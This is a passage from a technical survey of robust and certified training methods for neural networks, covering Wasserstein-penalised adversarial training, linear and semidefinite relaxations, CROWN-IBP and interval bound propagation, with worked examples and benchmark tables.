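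Finding the worst distribution within a fixed limit is intractable for a deep network. Sinha and colleagues therefore replace the limit with a price λ per unit of squared distance, and train on the penalised objective

minimise over θ the value of max over P of [ average loss under P − λW(P, P₀) ]

where P₀ is the distribution of the training data. There is no longer a shared budget to divide among the inputs, so the adversary can decide on each move separately. Write ℓ(z) for the loss at z under the current weights and the original label. The inner maximum then equals the average over the training inputs of

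φ(x) = max over z of [ ℓ(z) − λ‖z − x‖² ]

The dual form of the problem replaces a search over all distributions with one search per training input, much as in ordinary adversarial training.

The dual form also bounds the average loss when the adversary is limited to a Wasserstein distance of at most ρ. The penalty is then at most λρ, so the average loss is at most λρ plus the average of φ. This holds for every λ, and the same reasoning works for a single input that may move by up to √ρ. With cross-entropy, a bound below ln 2 at one input would certify the prediction there.

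### Why a high price makes the search exact

The bound requires the true value of φ, and so the true maximum. Suppose the gradient of ℓ has Lipschitz constant K, meaning that it changes by at most K per unit of distance. Along any straight line, the second derivative of ℓ is then at most K. The second derivative of the penalty term is −2λ. The two add up to at most K − 2λ, which is negative whenever

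λ > K/2

The penalised loss then curves downwards everywhere, so it has exactly one peak. Gradient ascent with a suitable step size reaches that peak from any starting point, and its error shrinks by a constant factor at each step. Sinha and colleagues state the threshold as K rather than K/2 because they allow any cost function whose curvature is at least 1, and squared distance has a curvature of 2.

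A single peak also rules out ties for the maximum, so by Danskin's theorem the gradient at the peak is the true gradient of φ with respect to the weights.

ReLU networks do not meet the condition because the slope of a ReLU jumps at zero, so no finite K exists. Sinha and colleagues instead use exponential linear units, which replace the sharp corner with a smooth curve.

The two-ReLU function g from the first section shows what happens on either side of the threshold. Its slope is −1 until 0.5 and 3 after that. If we round off the corner so that the slope rises steadily from −1 to 3 between 0.45 and 0.55, the slope changes by 4 over a distance of 0.1, so K = 40 and the threshold is λ = 20. The input is x = 0.4, where the loss is 0.1.

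At λ = 2.5, well below the threshold, the penalised loss has two peaks. One is at z = 0.2, where the loss is 0.3 and the penalty is 0.1, for a net value of 0.2. The other is at z = 1.0, where the loss is 1.5 and the penalty is 0.9, for a net value of 0.6. Gradient ascent from x moves left and stops at the lower peak. If we mistake that peak's net value for φ, the bound for moves of up to 0.3 is 2.5 × 0.09 + 0.2 = 0.425. This bound is false because the true worst loss in that range is 0.6, at z = 0.7.

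At λ = 25, the loss minus the penalty has one peak, at 0.38, where the loss is 0.12, the penalty is 0.01 and the difference is 0.11. Gradient ascent finds this peak. For moves of up to 0.02, the bound is 25 × 0.0004 + 0.11 = 0.12, which is exact. For moves of up to 0.3, the bound is 2.36, which is still sound but almost four times the true value.

At λ = 25 the adversary moves only 0.02, so training would never reach the steep slope beyond 0.5. If the bend were sharper, with the slope changing over a distance of 0.01 instead of 0.1, λ would have to exceed 200 and the adversary would move less than 0.0025.

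The threshold is sufficient but not necessary. In this example, gradient ascent from x finds the higher peak whenever λ is above 5. But we know that only because we can see the whole function, which nobody can do for a deep network.

### What the theorems guarantee

The training procedure alternates between gradient ascent on the penalised loss and a gradient step on the weights. Sinha and colleagues prove that, with λ above the threshold, the average squared gradient of the penalised objective falls towards a floor at a rate of 1/√T over T steps. Ordinary training on a non-convex loss has the same rate. The floor depends on how close the ascent gets to the maximum, and the guarantee weakens without limit as λ approaches the threshold. A small gradient means training has levelled off, but the worst-case loss can still be high.

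Their generalisation theorem covers data outside the training set. With n training examples, and with probability at least 1 − e^(−t), the worst-case average loss over all distributions within distance ρ of the true one is at most

λρ + (average of φ over the training set) + an error term

The theorem holds for all weights and all budgets at once, so it applies to whatever model training produces. For a fixed model class and confidence level, the error term shrinks like 1/√n with n training examples, but it grows with the complexity of the network. Under further assumptions, it scales roughly like √(d/n) for a model with d weights, so the bound is little help when a network has more weights than training examples. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be too large for security-critical uses, and they leave the error term out of their plots. They also point out that the dual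 bound applies directly to a labelled test set, without an error term. A further theorem shows that the average distance the adversary moves training examples is close to the average distance it moves new ones.

### Experiments with small penalised models

Sinha and colleagues mainly tested the method on MNIST, using a small convolutional network with λ at about 0.37. They compared the method with ordinary training and with three kinds of training on attacks, including PGD. Every network classified at least 99% of unaltered test images correctly. Under PGD attacks in both the l2 and l-infinity norms, the network trained with the penalty made the fewest errors. Training with the penalty took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about as long as other adversarial training.

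At this λ, the penalised loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training images, so the exactness argument did not cover the remaining 2%. When the team halved λ to train against a stronger adversary, strong concavity failed for more than 10% of the images. They write that at large budgets the method becomes "another heuristic". Networks trained with it also did worse than networks trained on l-infinity attacks once the test attacks were large.

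A second experiment used a simulated cart that must keep a pole upright for up to 400 time steps. During learning, an adversary shifted the state that followed each action. The robust controller and an ordinary one both performed almost perfectly in the original simulation. With a pole twice as heavy, the robust controller lasted 334 steps on average and the ordinary one 150. With gravity five times as strong, the robust controller lasted 398.5 steps and the ordinary one 189.8. These results suggest that the penalty helps when physical conditions change, but they are weak evidence about deep networks because the controller stored its values in a table.

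### The adversary that hardly moves

The toy example points to the main objection, which *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) sets out for neural networks. Nobody has a practical way to compute K for a large network. Even the network's Lipschitz constant is NP-hard to compute, and upper bounds on it reach about a million for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Bounding how fast the gradient changes is usually at least as hard. A λ large enough to guarantee concavity keeps the adversary close to the original data, so the method becomes nearly ordinary training.

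At the maximum, the gradient of the loss equals the gradient of the penalty, so ∇ℓ(z) = 2λ(z − x). The adversary therefore moves the input by the length of the loss gradient divided by 2λ. If that length never exceeds G, every move is shorter than G/K when λ is above the threshold. With G = 10 and K = 10,000, every move is shorter than 0.001, whereas the standard l2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

The MNIST experiment is a partial answer to the objection. A penalty of 0.37 was enough for nearly all the images, so the curvature that matters can be far lower than a worst-case bound on K suggests. However, Sinha and colleagues say they checked the condition only approximately, by computing the curvature at each training input, which could miss sharper curvature between an input and its worst-case destination. They also claim only small to moderate robustness, which is consistent with the objection.

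Some researchers have avoided the threshold by giving up the exact maximum. Bai and colleagues approximate the worst-case loss for a small budget δ by the ordinary loss plus δ times an average gradient size, which in the l2 version is the root mean square of the gradient lengths. The approximation requires only that the loss have a bounded slope, and its error vanishes faster than δ, but it does not bound the worst-case loss at any particular δ. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, Wen and Yang (2025) drop the Wasserstein limit and instead consider only distributions that a diffusion model can generate while still fitting the original data. They prove that their method converges to an approximately stationary point, and they test it on energy forecasts rather than against attacks.

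### Coordinating the adversary's moves

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues keep λ low enough for the adversary to be dangerous and accept that the penalised loss will have many peaks. To find better peaks, they use the fact that the searches for two inputs with the same label explore the same loss surface and differ only in the point from which the distance penalty is measured. A good destination for one input may therefore be good for the other.

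They prove that an optimal adversary's moves must be cyclically monotone, meaning that reassigning the destinations among the inputs cannot lower the total squared distance. Otherwise, the adversary could reach the same set of points, and so cause the same total loss, with a smaller penalty. This holds for every λ.

Independent gradient ascent can violate the condition. In one of the paper's examples, with λ = 3, the input (−1, 1) moves to (2.17, 1.98) and the input (1, −1) moves to (−3.96, −2.00). The squared distances total about 36.6. Swapping the two destinations reduces the total to about 28.0 and leaves the losses unchanged, so the original moves cannot have been optimal. However, an adversary can satisfy the condition and still be weak. For example, an adversary that leaves every input unchanged satisfies it.

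The paper proposes two methods. In multi-start particle ascent, all the inputs in a training batch share a pool of candidate points. Each input moves to the candidate that gives it the highest penalised loss, then moves from there by gradient ascent. These two steps repeat for several rounds, and a final reassignment makes the moves cyclically monotone within the batch. The other method trains a second neural network, designed to be convex in its input, and uses that network's gradient as the destination for each input. These moves are cyclically monotone because the gradient of a convex function always is.

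Only multi-start particle ascent has an optimality theorem. For any λ above zero and any tolerance, its average penalised loss falls short of the maximum by at most that tolerance, with probability approaching one as the batch grows. The convex-network method is cyclically monotone by construction, but it is not guaranteed to find the maximum or come close.

The proof relies on the data more than on the gradient ascent. For almost every input, a large enough batch contains another input close to its best destination, and the reassignment step selects that point or a better one. The theorem therefore holds for any number of ascent steps. It assumes a smooth loss and a data distribution with positive density everywhere. Images don't meet the second assumption because pixel values are confined to a fixed range.

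The required batch size is a much greater obstacle because, as Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues note, it grows exponentially with the number of input coordinates. The proof requires the batch to cover a large ball with small ones. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so if the large ball's radius is only four times that of the small ones, some small ball has a probability of at most 2^(−3072). The theorem then requires a batch of more than 10^924 images, whereas the experiments used 256.

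The theorem also applies to a single set of weights. A separate result shows that training against a nearly optimal adversary is nearly optimal, but it assumes the loss is convex in the weights, which is false for deep networks.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues took an 18-layer image network that had already undergone ordinary training and trained it for 50 more epochs (passes through the data) with each method. The methods that penalize distance used λ = 30. The test attacks could change each image by up to 0.5 in the l2 norm, so the scores are not comparable with the l-infinity results in the previous section.

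| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.12% | 14.76% | 0.20% | not given |
| Standard PGD training | 90.05% | 53.37% | 50.26% | 659 |
| Penalty, independent ascent | 90.08% | 52.41% | 48.86% | 1,320 |
| Penalty, unconstrained network | 89.46% | 50.34% | 44.27% | 11,051 |
| Penalty, multi-start particle ascent | 91.39% | 55.31% | 54.47% | 3,612 |
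| Penalty, convex network | 91.41% | 58.11% | 57.71% | 4,037 |

Both new methods beat standard PGD training on clean and attacked images, but took about 5.5 and 6.1 times as long to run. Independent ascent, the method of Sinha and colleagues applied below its threshold, did slightly worse than PGD training, so penalizing distance does not by itself explain the gains.

The best evidence that the geometry helps comes from comparing the two learned adversaries. Their networks have the same depth and width, but the convex one led to a robust accuracy more than 13 points higher than the unconstrained one. The wider pattern is less clear. The paper measures how much distance each adversary wastes compared with the best reshuffling. Among the methods other than the paper's own two, the most wasteful adversary, a sampling method from 2025, produced the most robust classifier, at 50.37%. Multi-start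 particle ascent also took 30 gradient steps per batch, while PGD training took 20, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation.

The paper says the gap of only 0.4 points between PGD and AutoAttack certifies that the convex-network method's gain is not due to gradient masking. The small gap is good evidence against masking, but both numbers come from attacks, so 57.71% is an upper estimate of the true robust accuracy. Getting a lower estimate from the dual bound would require computing φ exactly or bounding it from above, which the search does not do because it may stop at a local maximum that is not the global one.

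## Training on linear relaxations: the Wong and Kolter bound

Two groups independently found upper bounds on a deep network's worst-case loss that are fast enough to compute during training, and both presented them at conferences in 2018. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, used linear programming, and their method works for networks with several layers. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, used semidefinite programming, a more general kind of convex optimisation, but their method could handle only one hidden layer.

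### The triangle relaxation

The ReLUs are the only part of a ReLU network that linear programming cannot represent. Suppose we know that the input z to some ReLU stays between l and u. If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is always active or always inactive, and in either case it is linear. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is unstable. Wong and Kolter then replace the exact rule for its output a with three inequalities:

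a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of a against z, these enclose a triangle. For l = −1 and u = 1, the upper edge is a = (z + 1)/2. At z = 0 the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.5, whereas the real ReLU outputs 0.

Because the relaxed network can produce every output of the real one, its smallest margin is a sound lower bound on the true minimum.

The relaxation sometimes gives the exact maximum. One example is g, the two-ReLU function from the first section, with x between 0.1 and 0.7. The upper edges of its two triangles are (2/3)(0.7 − x) and (1/3)(x − 0.1). Adding the first to three times the second gives an upper bound on g of 0.367 + x/3. The largest value of this bound is 0.6, at x = 0.7, which is also the true maximum of g.

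In deeper networks, slack in one layer widens the triangles in the next. For example, a network can compute the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1 as x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂). The ReLU's input, x₁ − x₂, ranges from −1 to 1. When both inputs are 1, the triangle allows the ReLU to output 0.5, so the bound on the result is 1.5 instead of 1. If the network then compares this result with a third input in the same way, the upper bound on the second ReLU's input is 1.5, so its triangle is larger and the bound on the result rises to 1.9. Each further comparison turns a bound of U into U + 1/(U + 1). With ten inputs and nine ReLUs in sequence, the relaxation allows an output of 3.79, although the true maximum is still 1.

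### A bound from one backward pass

Solving a linear program for every training image and every rival class would take too long. Wong and Kolter avoid this by using duality. The dual of a minimisation problem is a maximisation problem whose value at any feasible point is at most the original problem's minimum. They can therefore get a sound lower bound from any feasible dual point without solving the linear program.

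They showed that a backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network produces such a point. In effect, the pass starts from the margin, written as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, and replaces each unstable ReLU with a straight line. Where the weight is negative, a higher output lowers the margin, so the line is the triangle's upper edge. Where the weight is positive, it is a line αz through the origin, with a slope α between 0 and 1. The pass then multiplies by the previous layer's weights and repeats the replacement until it reaches the input. The result is a linear function v · x′ + b that the margin never falls below for any permitted x′, and the formula for linear classifiers supplies its worst case:

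margin ≥ v · x + b − ε‖v‖₁

Every choice of α is sound, but some give much tighter bounds. Suppose we want a lower bound on g, whose true minimum over the interval is 0. Wong and Kolter make each lower line parallel to the upper edge, so α = u/(u − l), which gives a lower bound of −0.133. Slopes of 1 for the first ReLU and 0 for the second give −0.2. Setting both slopes to 0 gives the exact minimum.

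The triangles also require l and u for every hidden neuron. The same calculation gives these bounds one layer at a time, treating each neuron in turn as if it were the output. This step takes the most computation because it needs one pass for every input coordinate and another for every unstable ReLU. The margin bounds then go into the cross-entropy loss. The calculation is differentiable, so ordinary gradient descent can lower the resulting bound on the loss.

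The same bound can screen inputs after deployment, when the correct label is unknown, by using the predicted class in its place. If the calculation succeeds for an input x, then x cannot be an adversarial example made from an input that the network classifies correctly. If it fails, x may still be harmless.

### The first results

For MNIST with epsilon at 0.1, Wong and Kolter trained a network with two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 100 units. Its clean accuracy was 98.20%, its accuracy under PGD was 95.89% and its certified accuracy was 94.18%, so its true robust accuracy lay within a range of less than two points. An ordinarily trained network with the same architecture scored 98.93% on clean images, 18.32% under PGD and 0% certified. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset of clothing images, certified accuracy was 65.47%, and clean accuracy was 78.27%, compared with 90.64% under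 ordinary training.

Training on MNIST took about five hours on one graphics processor. Wong and Kolter estimated that their method required 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

The bound was tight because training had left few ReLUs unstable. About 90% of the ReLUs in the last hidden layer were always inactive, and some convolutional filters consisted entirely of zeros. The network had become easy to verify partly because it had lost capacity, a problem that grew worse on harder images.

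Raghunathan and colleagues instead bounded how steeply the margin can change anywhere in the perturbation set. With one hidden layer, the gradient depends on the input only through which hidden units are active. Finding the largest gradient over all combinations of active units resembles MAXCUT, an NP-hard graph-partitioning problem that already had a good semidefinite relaxation. The resulting bound on the change in the margin depends only on the weights, so one calculation per pair of classes covers every input. Here too, any dual point gives a sound bound.

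They compared two MNIST networks, each with one hidden layer of 500 units. They trained one on the semidefinite bound. Wong and Kolter supplied the other, which was trained on the linear bound. Epsilon was again 0.1.

| Training bound | Accuracy under PGD | Certified by the semidefinite bound | Certified by the linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite | 85% | 65% | 1% |
| Linear | 78% | 7% | 74% |

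Both networks resist attacks, but each bound is almost useless on the network trained with the other bound. A low certified accuracy may therefore reflect a mismatch between the network and the proof method more than a lack of robustness.

*Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) later introduced a tighter semidefinite relaxation for ReLU networks of any depth. It gave meaningful certificates for three networks that had been trained without it. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) studied a least-squares version of the attack problem and proved that this type of certificate is exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions. With several hidden layers, it is usually conservative.

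### Random projections and learned verifiers

The computation needed for the linear bound grew with the square of the number of hidden units, which ruled out large networks. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong et al., 2018) reduced this to linear growth by estimating the terms that took the most computation. One of these is ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of a vector v. If we multiply each entry of v by an independent draw from the standard Cauchy distribution and add up the results, the absolute value of the total has median ‖v‖₁. A program can therefore estimate ‖v‖₁ by sending 50 random vectors through the network and taking the median absolute value of the outputs, instead of making one pass for each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 input coordinates.

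The estimate can be too low, so the training loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss. The certificates remain sound because the final test can use the exact bound. On MNIST at 0.1, training a small network with projections instead of the exact bound lowered its certified accuracy only slightly, from 95.52% to 95.01%.

Wong and colleagues also extended the dual to networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the layers that follow. Their largest CIFAR-10 network had 107,496 hidden units and took 28 minutes per epoch to train. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, it reached 68.28% clean and 53.89% certified accuracy. At 8/255 the figures were 28.67% and 21.78%, so it classified fewer unaltered images correctly than the 2017 PGD network did under attack. At that budget, the smallest network did better than one with ten times as many hidden units,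 which suggests that capacity was not the limit. Wong and colleagues blamed the bound, which penalises weights so heavily that many become zero.

They tried to recover some accuracy with a cascade, in which each new network trains on and classifies only the inputs that earlier networks fail to certify. This raised the certified figure at 2/255 to 63.59%, but that figure may overstate the cascade's robustness. The first network may certify x but fail to certify an altered input x′, even though it predicts the same class for both. The cascade would then pass x′ to a later network, which could predict a different class.

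Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) used duality differently in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*. Their dual problem has no constraints, so any dual values give a sound bound, including values predicted by a neural network. They trained a second network to predict good dual values from the classifier's activations and the correct label, while training the classifier to be easier to verify. An inaccurate prediction only loosens the bound. If the second network always outputs zero, the method reduces to interval arithmetic.

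### CROWN-IBP

Interval arithmetic needs much less computation than a linear relaxation, but it ignores dependences between neurons. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) combined the two in CROWN-IBP. A forward pass uses intervals to find the bounds l and u for every hidden neuron. A single backward pass from the margins then applies CROWN, a linear relaxation that sets α to 1 for an unstable ReLU if u exceeds |l| and to 0 otherwise.

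This removes the slow step. In a network with L layers of n neurons, a full linear relaxation takes on the order of Ln times as long as an ordinary forward pass. The backward pass of CROWN-IBP takes only about C times as long, where C is the number of classes (ten for CIFAR-10). On a small MNIST network, the method of Wong and colleagues was 8 times slower than CROWN-IBP, even with random projections, and used 4 times as much memory.

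The training loss uses a weighted average of the interval bound and the linear CROWN-IBP bound on each margin, which is sound because both bounds are sound. Training usually starts with all the weight on the linear bound, which keeps the early stages stable, and gradually shifts the weight to the interval bound. For perturbations of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues kept all the weight on the linear bound throughout.

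Although interval arithmetic is cruder, neither it nor the Wong and Kolter bound is always better in practice. For a CIFAR-10 network trained on interval bounds at 8/255, interval arithmetic certified 26.66% of test images, CROWN 17.32%, and the Wong and Kolter bound 8.56%. The function g shows how this can happen. Interval arithmetic gives its exact minimum of 0, because no ReLU output is negative, while both fixed rules for choosing α give negative lower bounds. The full triangle relaxation would also give 0, so the looseness comes from the quick choice of a dual point.

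The table compares the CIFAR-10 results that Zhang and colleagues reported with the earlier ones. Later methods have overtaken all of them.

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, one network | 68.28% | 53.89% | 28.67% | 21.78% |
| Dvijotham and colleagues | not given | not given | 48.64% | 26.67% |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52% | 53.97% | 45.98% | 33.06% |

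CROWN-IBP's advantage is almost entirely at the larger budget. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that purely linear training constrains the network too much at that budget. In their MNIST experiment, the weights in one layer stopped growing under the older method and began to shrink as epsilon increased.

### The convex relaxation barrier

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether solving the relaxation exactly would avoid the large loss from quick dual points. It showed that the existing linear methods, including CROWN and Wong and Kolter's method, all approximate one problem, in which each ReLU is relaxed to its own triangle, so none of them can give a tighter bound than that problem's optimum. Choosing a different dual does not help, because even the dual of the exact, unrelaxed problem has the same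 optimum. The limit therefore also applies to learned verifiers of the kind that Dvijotham and colleagues trained.

Finding the best bound requires solving linear programs for every hidden neuron as well as for the output. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table gives certified accuracy on MNIST for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The last column gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy, based on the counterexamples the exact solver found within its one-hour time limit.

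| Training and test budget | Quick dual bound | Best triangle bound | Exact solver | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 24.15% | 34.30% | 51.33% | 79.57% |
| PGD, 0.1 | 28.66% | 38.41% | 65.63% | 83.75% |
| Wong and Kolter bound, 0.1 | 81.68% | 82.76% | 85.55% | 85.55% |

For the PGD network, solving the relaxation perfectly gains about 10 points but leaves at least 27 more that the exact solver could certify. These networks are tiny, and slack tends to grow with depth, so the triangle is a poor tool for certifying networks trained on attacks. When training has already made the triangles tight, as in the last row, even the quick bound comes within four points of the true value. Salman and colleagues therefore say that the barrier need not prevent good certified training.

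### Relaxing several neurons together

In the max network, max(0, x₁ − x₂) cannot exceed 1 − x₂, because x₁ is at most 1. Adding x₂ to both sides gives the correct bound of 1. A single triangle cannot express this inequality because it relates the ReLU's output only to the difference x₁ − x₂, not to x₂ itself. Tjandraatmadja and Anderson (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, derived the tightest constraints of this kind for a neuron whose inputs vary independently within intervals. Their method certified many more cases for a modest increase in computation.

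Replacing a network with another that computes the same function does not always make the triangle relaxation exact. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that the relaxation cannot give exact bounds for any finite ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs.

Other relaxations constrain several ReLUs jointly. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that these cannot always give exact bounds either, even if they relax each whole layer as tightly as a convex set allows. In one example, the first layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint, (1, 1). Any convex set that contains the first two points must also contain the midpoint. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 at every reachable point but 0 at the midpoint, so the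 relaxation cannot prove a lower bound above 0. Relaxing several layers jointly does not remove the problem unless the relaxation covers the full depth of the network. If it covers only a fixed fraction of the layers, some network makes the error arbitrarily large.

Mao and colleagues also found that the best layer-by-layer relaxation has an advantage over single triangles. Every continuous piecewise-linear function can be represented by a ReLU network that this relaxation bounds exactly. Their general construction builds the exact answer into the network, so it proves that such a network exists but does not help anyone find one.

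The practical obstacle to using joint relaxations is the computation they require. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) uses joint constraints inside a complete verifier, and *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) applies them only to a small, heuristically chosen subset of neurons to save time. Mao and colleagues suggest training on joint relaxations as well, but leave practical algorithms to future work. A tighter bound would not necessarily produce a better network, since *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) found that training on tighter relaxations gave worse certified robustness than training on plain intervals.

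## Training on interval bounds

Of the bounding methods in common use, interval bound propagation (IBP) gives the loosest bounds and takes the least computation. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev first used it to train certifiable networks in 2018. Later that year, *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham et al., 2018) changed the loss and the training schedule, and the resulting networks beat those trained with tighter bounds on most of the benchmarks tested.

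### How a box of inputs becomes a loss

IBP carries one interval per neuron through the network. An affine layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b. If each input interval has centre μ and radius r, the output intervals have

μ′ = Wμ + b  and  r′ = |W| r

where |W| is W with every weight replaced by its absolute value. This is the formula for linear classifiers again, applied to every neuron. The ReLU step applies max(0, z) to the two ends of each interval, so [−1, 3] becomes [0, 3].

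Each step gives the smallest possible interval for every neuron if the layer's inputs vary independently. After the first layer, they usually don't, because they all depend on the same image. All of IBP's errors come from treating these inputs as independent.

The last layer gives a lower and an upper bound on each class's score. Training computes the cross-entropy from the worst-case scores, which are the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bounds for all the others. The result is an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

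Gowal and colleagues tightened this step by bounding each margin directly. Suppose two classes have scores 3h and 2h, where the hidden neuron h lies in [0, 1]. Bounding the scores separately gives a margin of at least 0 − 2 = −2. Subtracting the weights first gives a margin of h, which is at least 0. For a small network on MNIST with epsilon at 0.4, this change cut the median share of test digits that IBP failed to certify from 30.09% to 26.21%.

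Interval bounds take about as much computation as two extra forward passes. On one graphics processor, an epoch for a small MNIST network took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with seven-step PGD and two minutes with the linear bound of Wong and colleagues, even when random projections were used to speed it up.

### Lost precision and what training does about it

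Suppose an input x lies in [0.4, 0.6], two hidden neurons both equal x, and the margin is the first neuron minus the second plus 0.1. The true margin is always 0.1, so the prediction is robust. Under IBP, each hidden neuron has centre 0.5 and radius 0.1. The margin's centre is 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.1 and its radius is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so IBP returns [−0.1, 0.3] and cannot certify the prediction. A margin of −0.1 would require the first neuron to be 0.4 while the second is 0.6, but both always equal x.

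Changing the two output weights from 1 and −1 to 0.4 and −0.4 leaves the network's function the same but reduces the radius to 0.08. IBP then returns [0.02, 0.18], which certifies the prediction. Both networks have the same ordinary loss at every input, so ordinary training cannot distinguish them, but the second has a lower interval loss.

A gradient step on the interval loss from the original weights raises both weights, but it raises the negative weight 1.5 times as much as the other. If training continues in that direction until the negative weight reaches zero, no cancellation remains and the interval is exact.

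Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, worked out when this happens for two-layer linear networks. An input reaches an output along one path per hidden neuron, and each path contributes the product of its two weights. The true effect of the input is the sum of these contributions, whereas IBP adds their absolute values. The interval is therefore exact only if, for each input and output, all the contributions have the same sign. Mao and colleagues define propagation tightness as the ratio of the smallest possible radius to the IBP radius. It is 1 when IBP is exact and 0 in the example above.

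The sign condition severely restricts the network. If every hidden neuron has nonzero connections to all the inputs and outputs, the signs of three entries in any two-by-two block of the combined matrix determine the fourth. Such a network cannot have exact intervals if it computes both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. In a 100-by-100 combined matrix, only 199 of the 10,000 signs can be chosen independently.

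A network can avoid this problem by setting some weights to zero, so that one neuron carries only x₁ and another only x₂. This is consistent with the extremely sparse first-layer filters that Gowal and colleagues saw in their trained networks.

For ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues measure tightness around a particular input, holding fixed which ReLUs are active. The table shows their results for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10.

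| Training method and budget | Clean accuracy | Propagation tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 | not given |
| IBP, 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 | not given |
| IBP, 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

Intervals are about a thousand times too wide for the first network but only about 2% too wide for the last. IBP bounds are loose for networks in general but nearly exact for networks trained on them. Training on IBP lowers clean accuracy by 18 points at the smaller budget and 27 at the larger.

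Sacrificing clean accuracy for high tightness does not always improve certified accuracy. In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues trained a smaller network at many values of epsilon. The regularisation that comes with high tightness lowered both certified and clean accuracy when epsilon was 0.005 or less (about 1.3/255), but raised certified accuracy from 0.01 upwards.

### Making training stable

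Networks start with random weights, so their paths have random signs and mostly cancel. Mao and colleagues prove that the initial tightness of a two-layer linear network falls as one over the square root of its width, which gives about 0.056 at a width of 500. Tightness also shrinks exponentially with depth. With six layers of that width it is below 0.0002, so the intervals start out more than 5,000 times too wide, and a loss computed from them is useless for guiding training.

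Gowal and colleagues dealt with this by starting at epsilon = 0 and raising it slowly to its target. In their MNIST experiments at 0.4, no network trained without this schedule got beyond 11.35% accuracy, which is what a network would score by calling every digit a 1. They also mixed in the ordinary loss:

loss = κ × (clean loss) + (1 − κ) × (interval loss)

κ starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 or 0 during training. For CIFAR-10, the final perturbation budget in training is 10% larger than the one used in testing.

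At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best network trained with interval bound propagation (IBP) had a certified accuracy of 32.04%, compared with 21.78% for Wong and colleagues. The 32.04% was computed with an exact solver, and intervals alone certified 31.56%. At 2/255, IBP had a lower certified accuracy than the linear bound, 50.02% compared with 53.89%. IBP also produced the first network with non-trivial certificates on ImageNet, using images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and an epsilon of 1/255. Its certified accuracy was 6.13%, and it classified only 15.96% of the images correctly without any attack, compared with 51.16% for an ordinarily trained network.

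IBP was fast per step but not in total, because the CIFAR-10 networks trained for 3,200 epochs on 32 of Google's tensor processing units.

In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) traced the need for long schedules to two problems. The first is that intervals explode at the start of training. With a standard initialisation, a layer whose neurons each have n inputs multiplies the average interval width by about √n/4, which is 45 for the largest layer in their experiments. They instead draw weights with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which keeps the average width constant from layer to layer. This keeps the numbers manageable but does not improve propagation tightness, because smaller weights shrink the true range of the outputs by the same factor.

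The second fault is that training switches off too many neurons. An always-inactive ReLU outputs the interval [0, 0], which has zero width, so minimising the interval loss tends to switch neurons off even when the classifier needs them. Shi and colleagues countered this with batch normalisation after every layer, which re-centres each neuron's values across the training batch. While epsilon is growing, they also penalise widening intervals and an imbalance between active and inactive neurons.

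With these changes, 160 epochs gave an average certified accuracy of 34.42% at 8/255, slightly more than CROWN-IBP had reached with 2,000 epochs and about 20 times the computation. Batch normalisation gave the largest gain, from 30.57% to 32.99%. Adding only the new initialisation lowered accuracy slightly, but adding the penalties as well raised it further.

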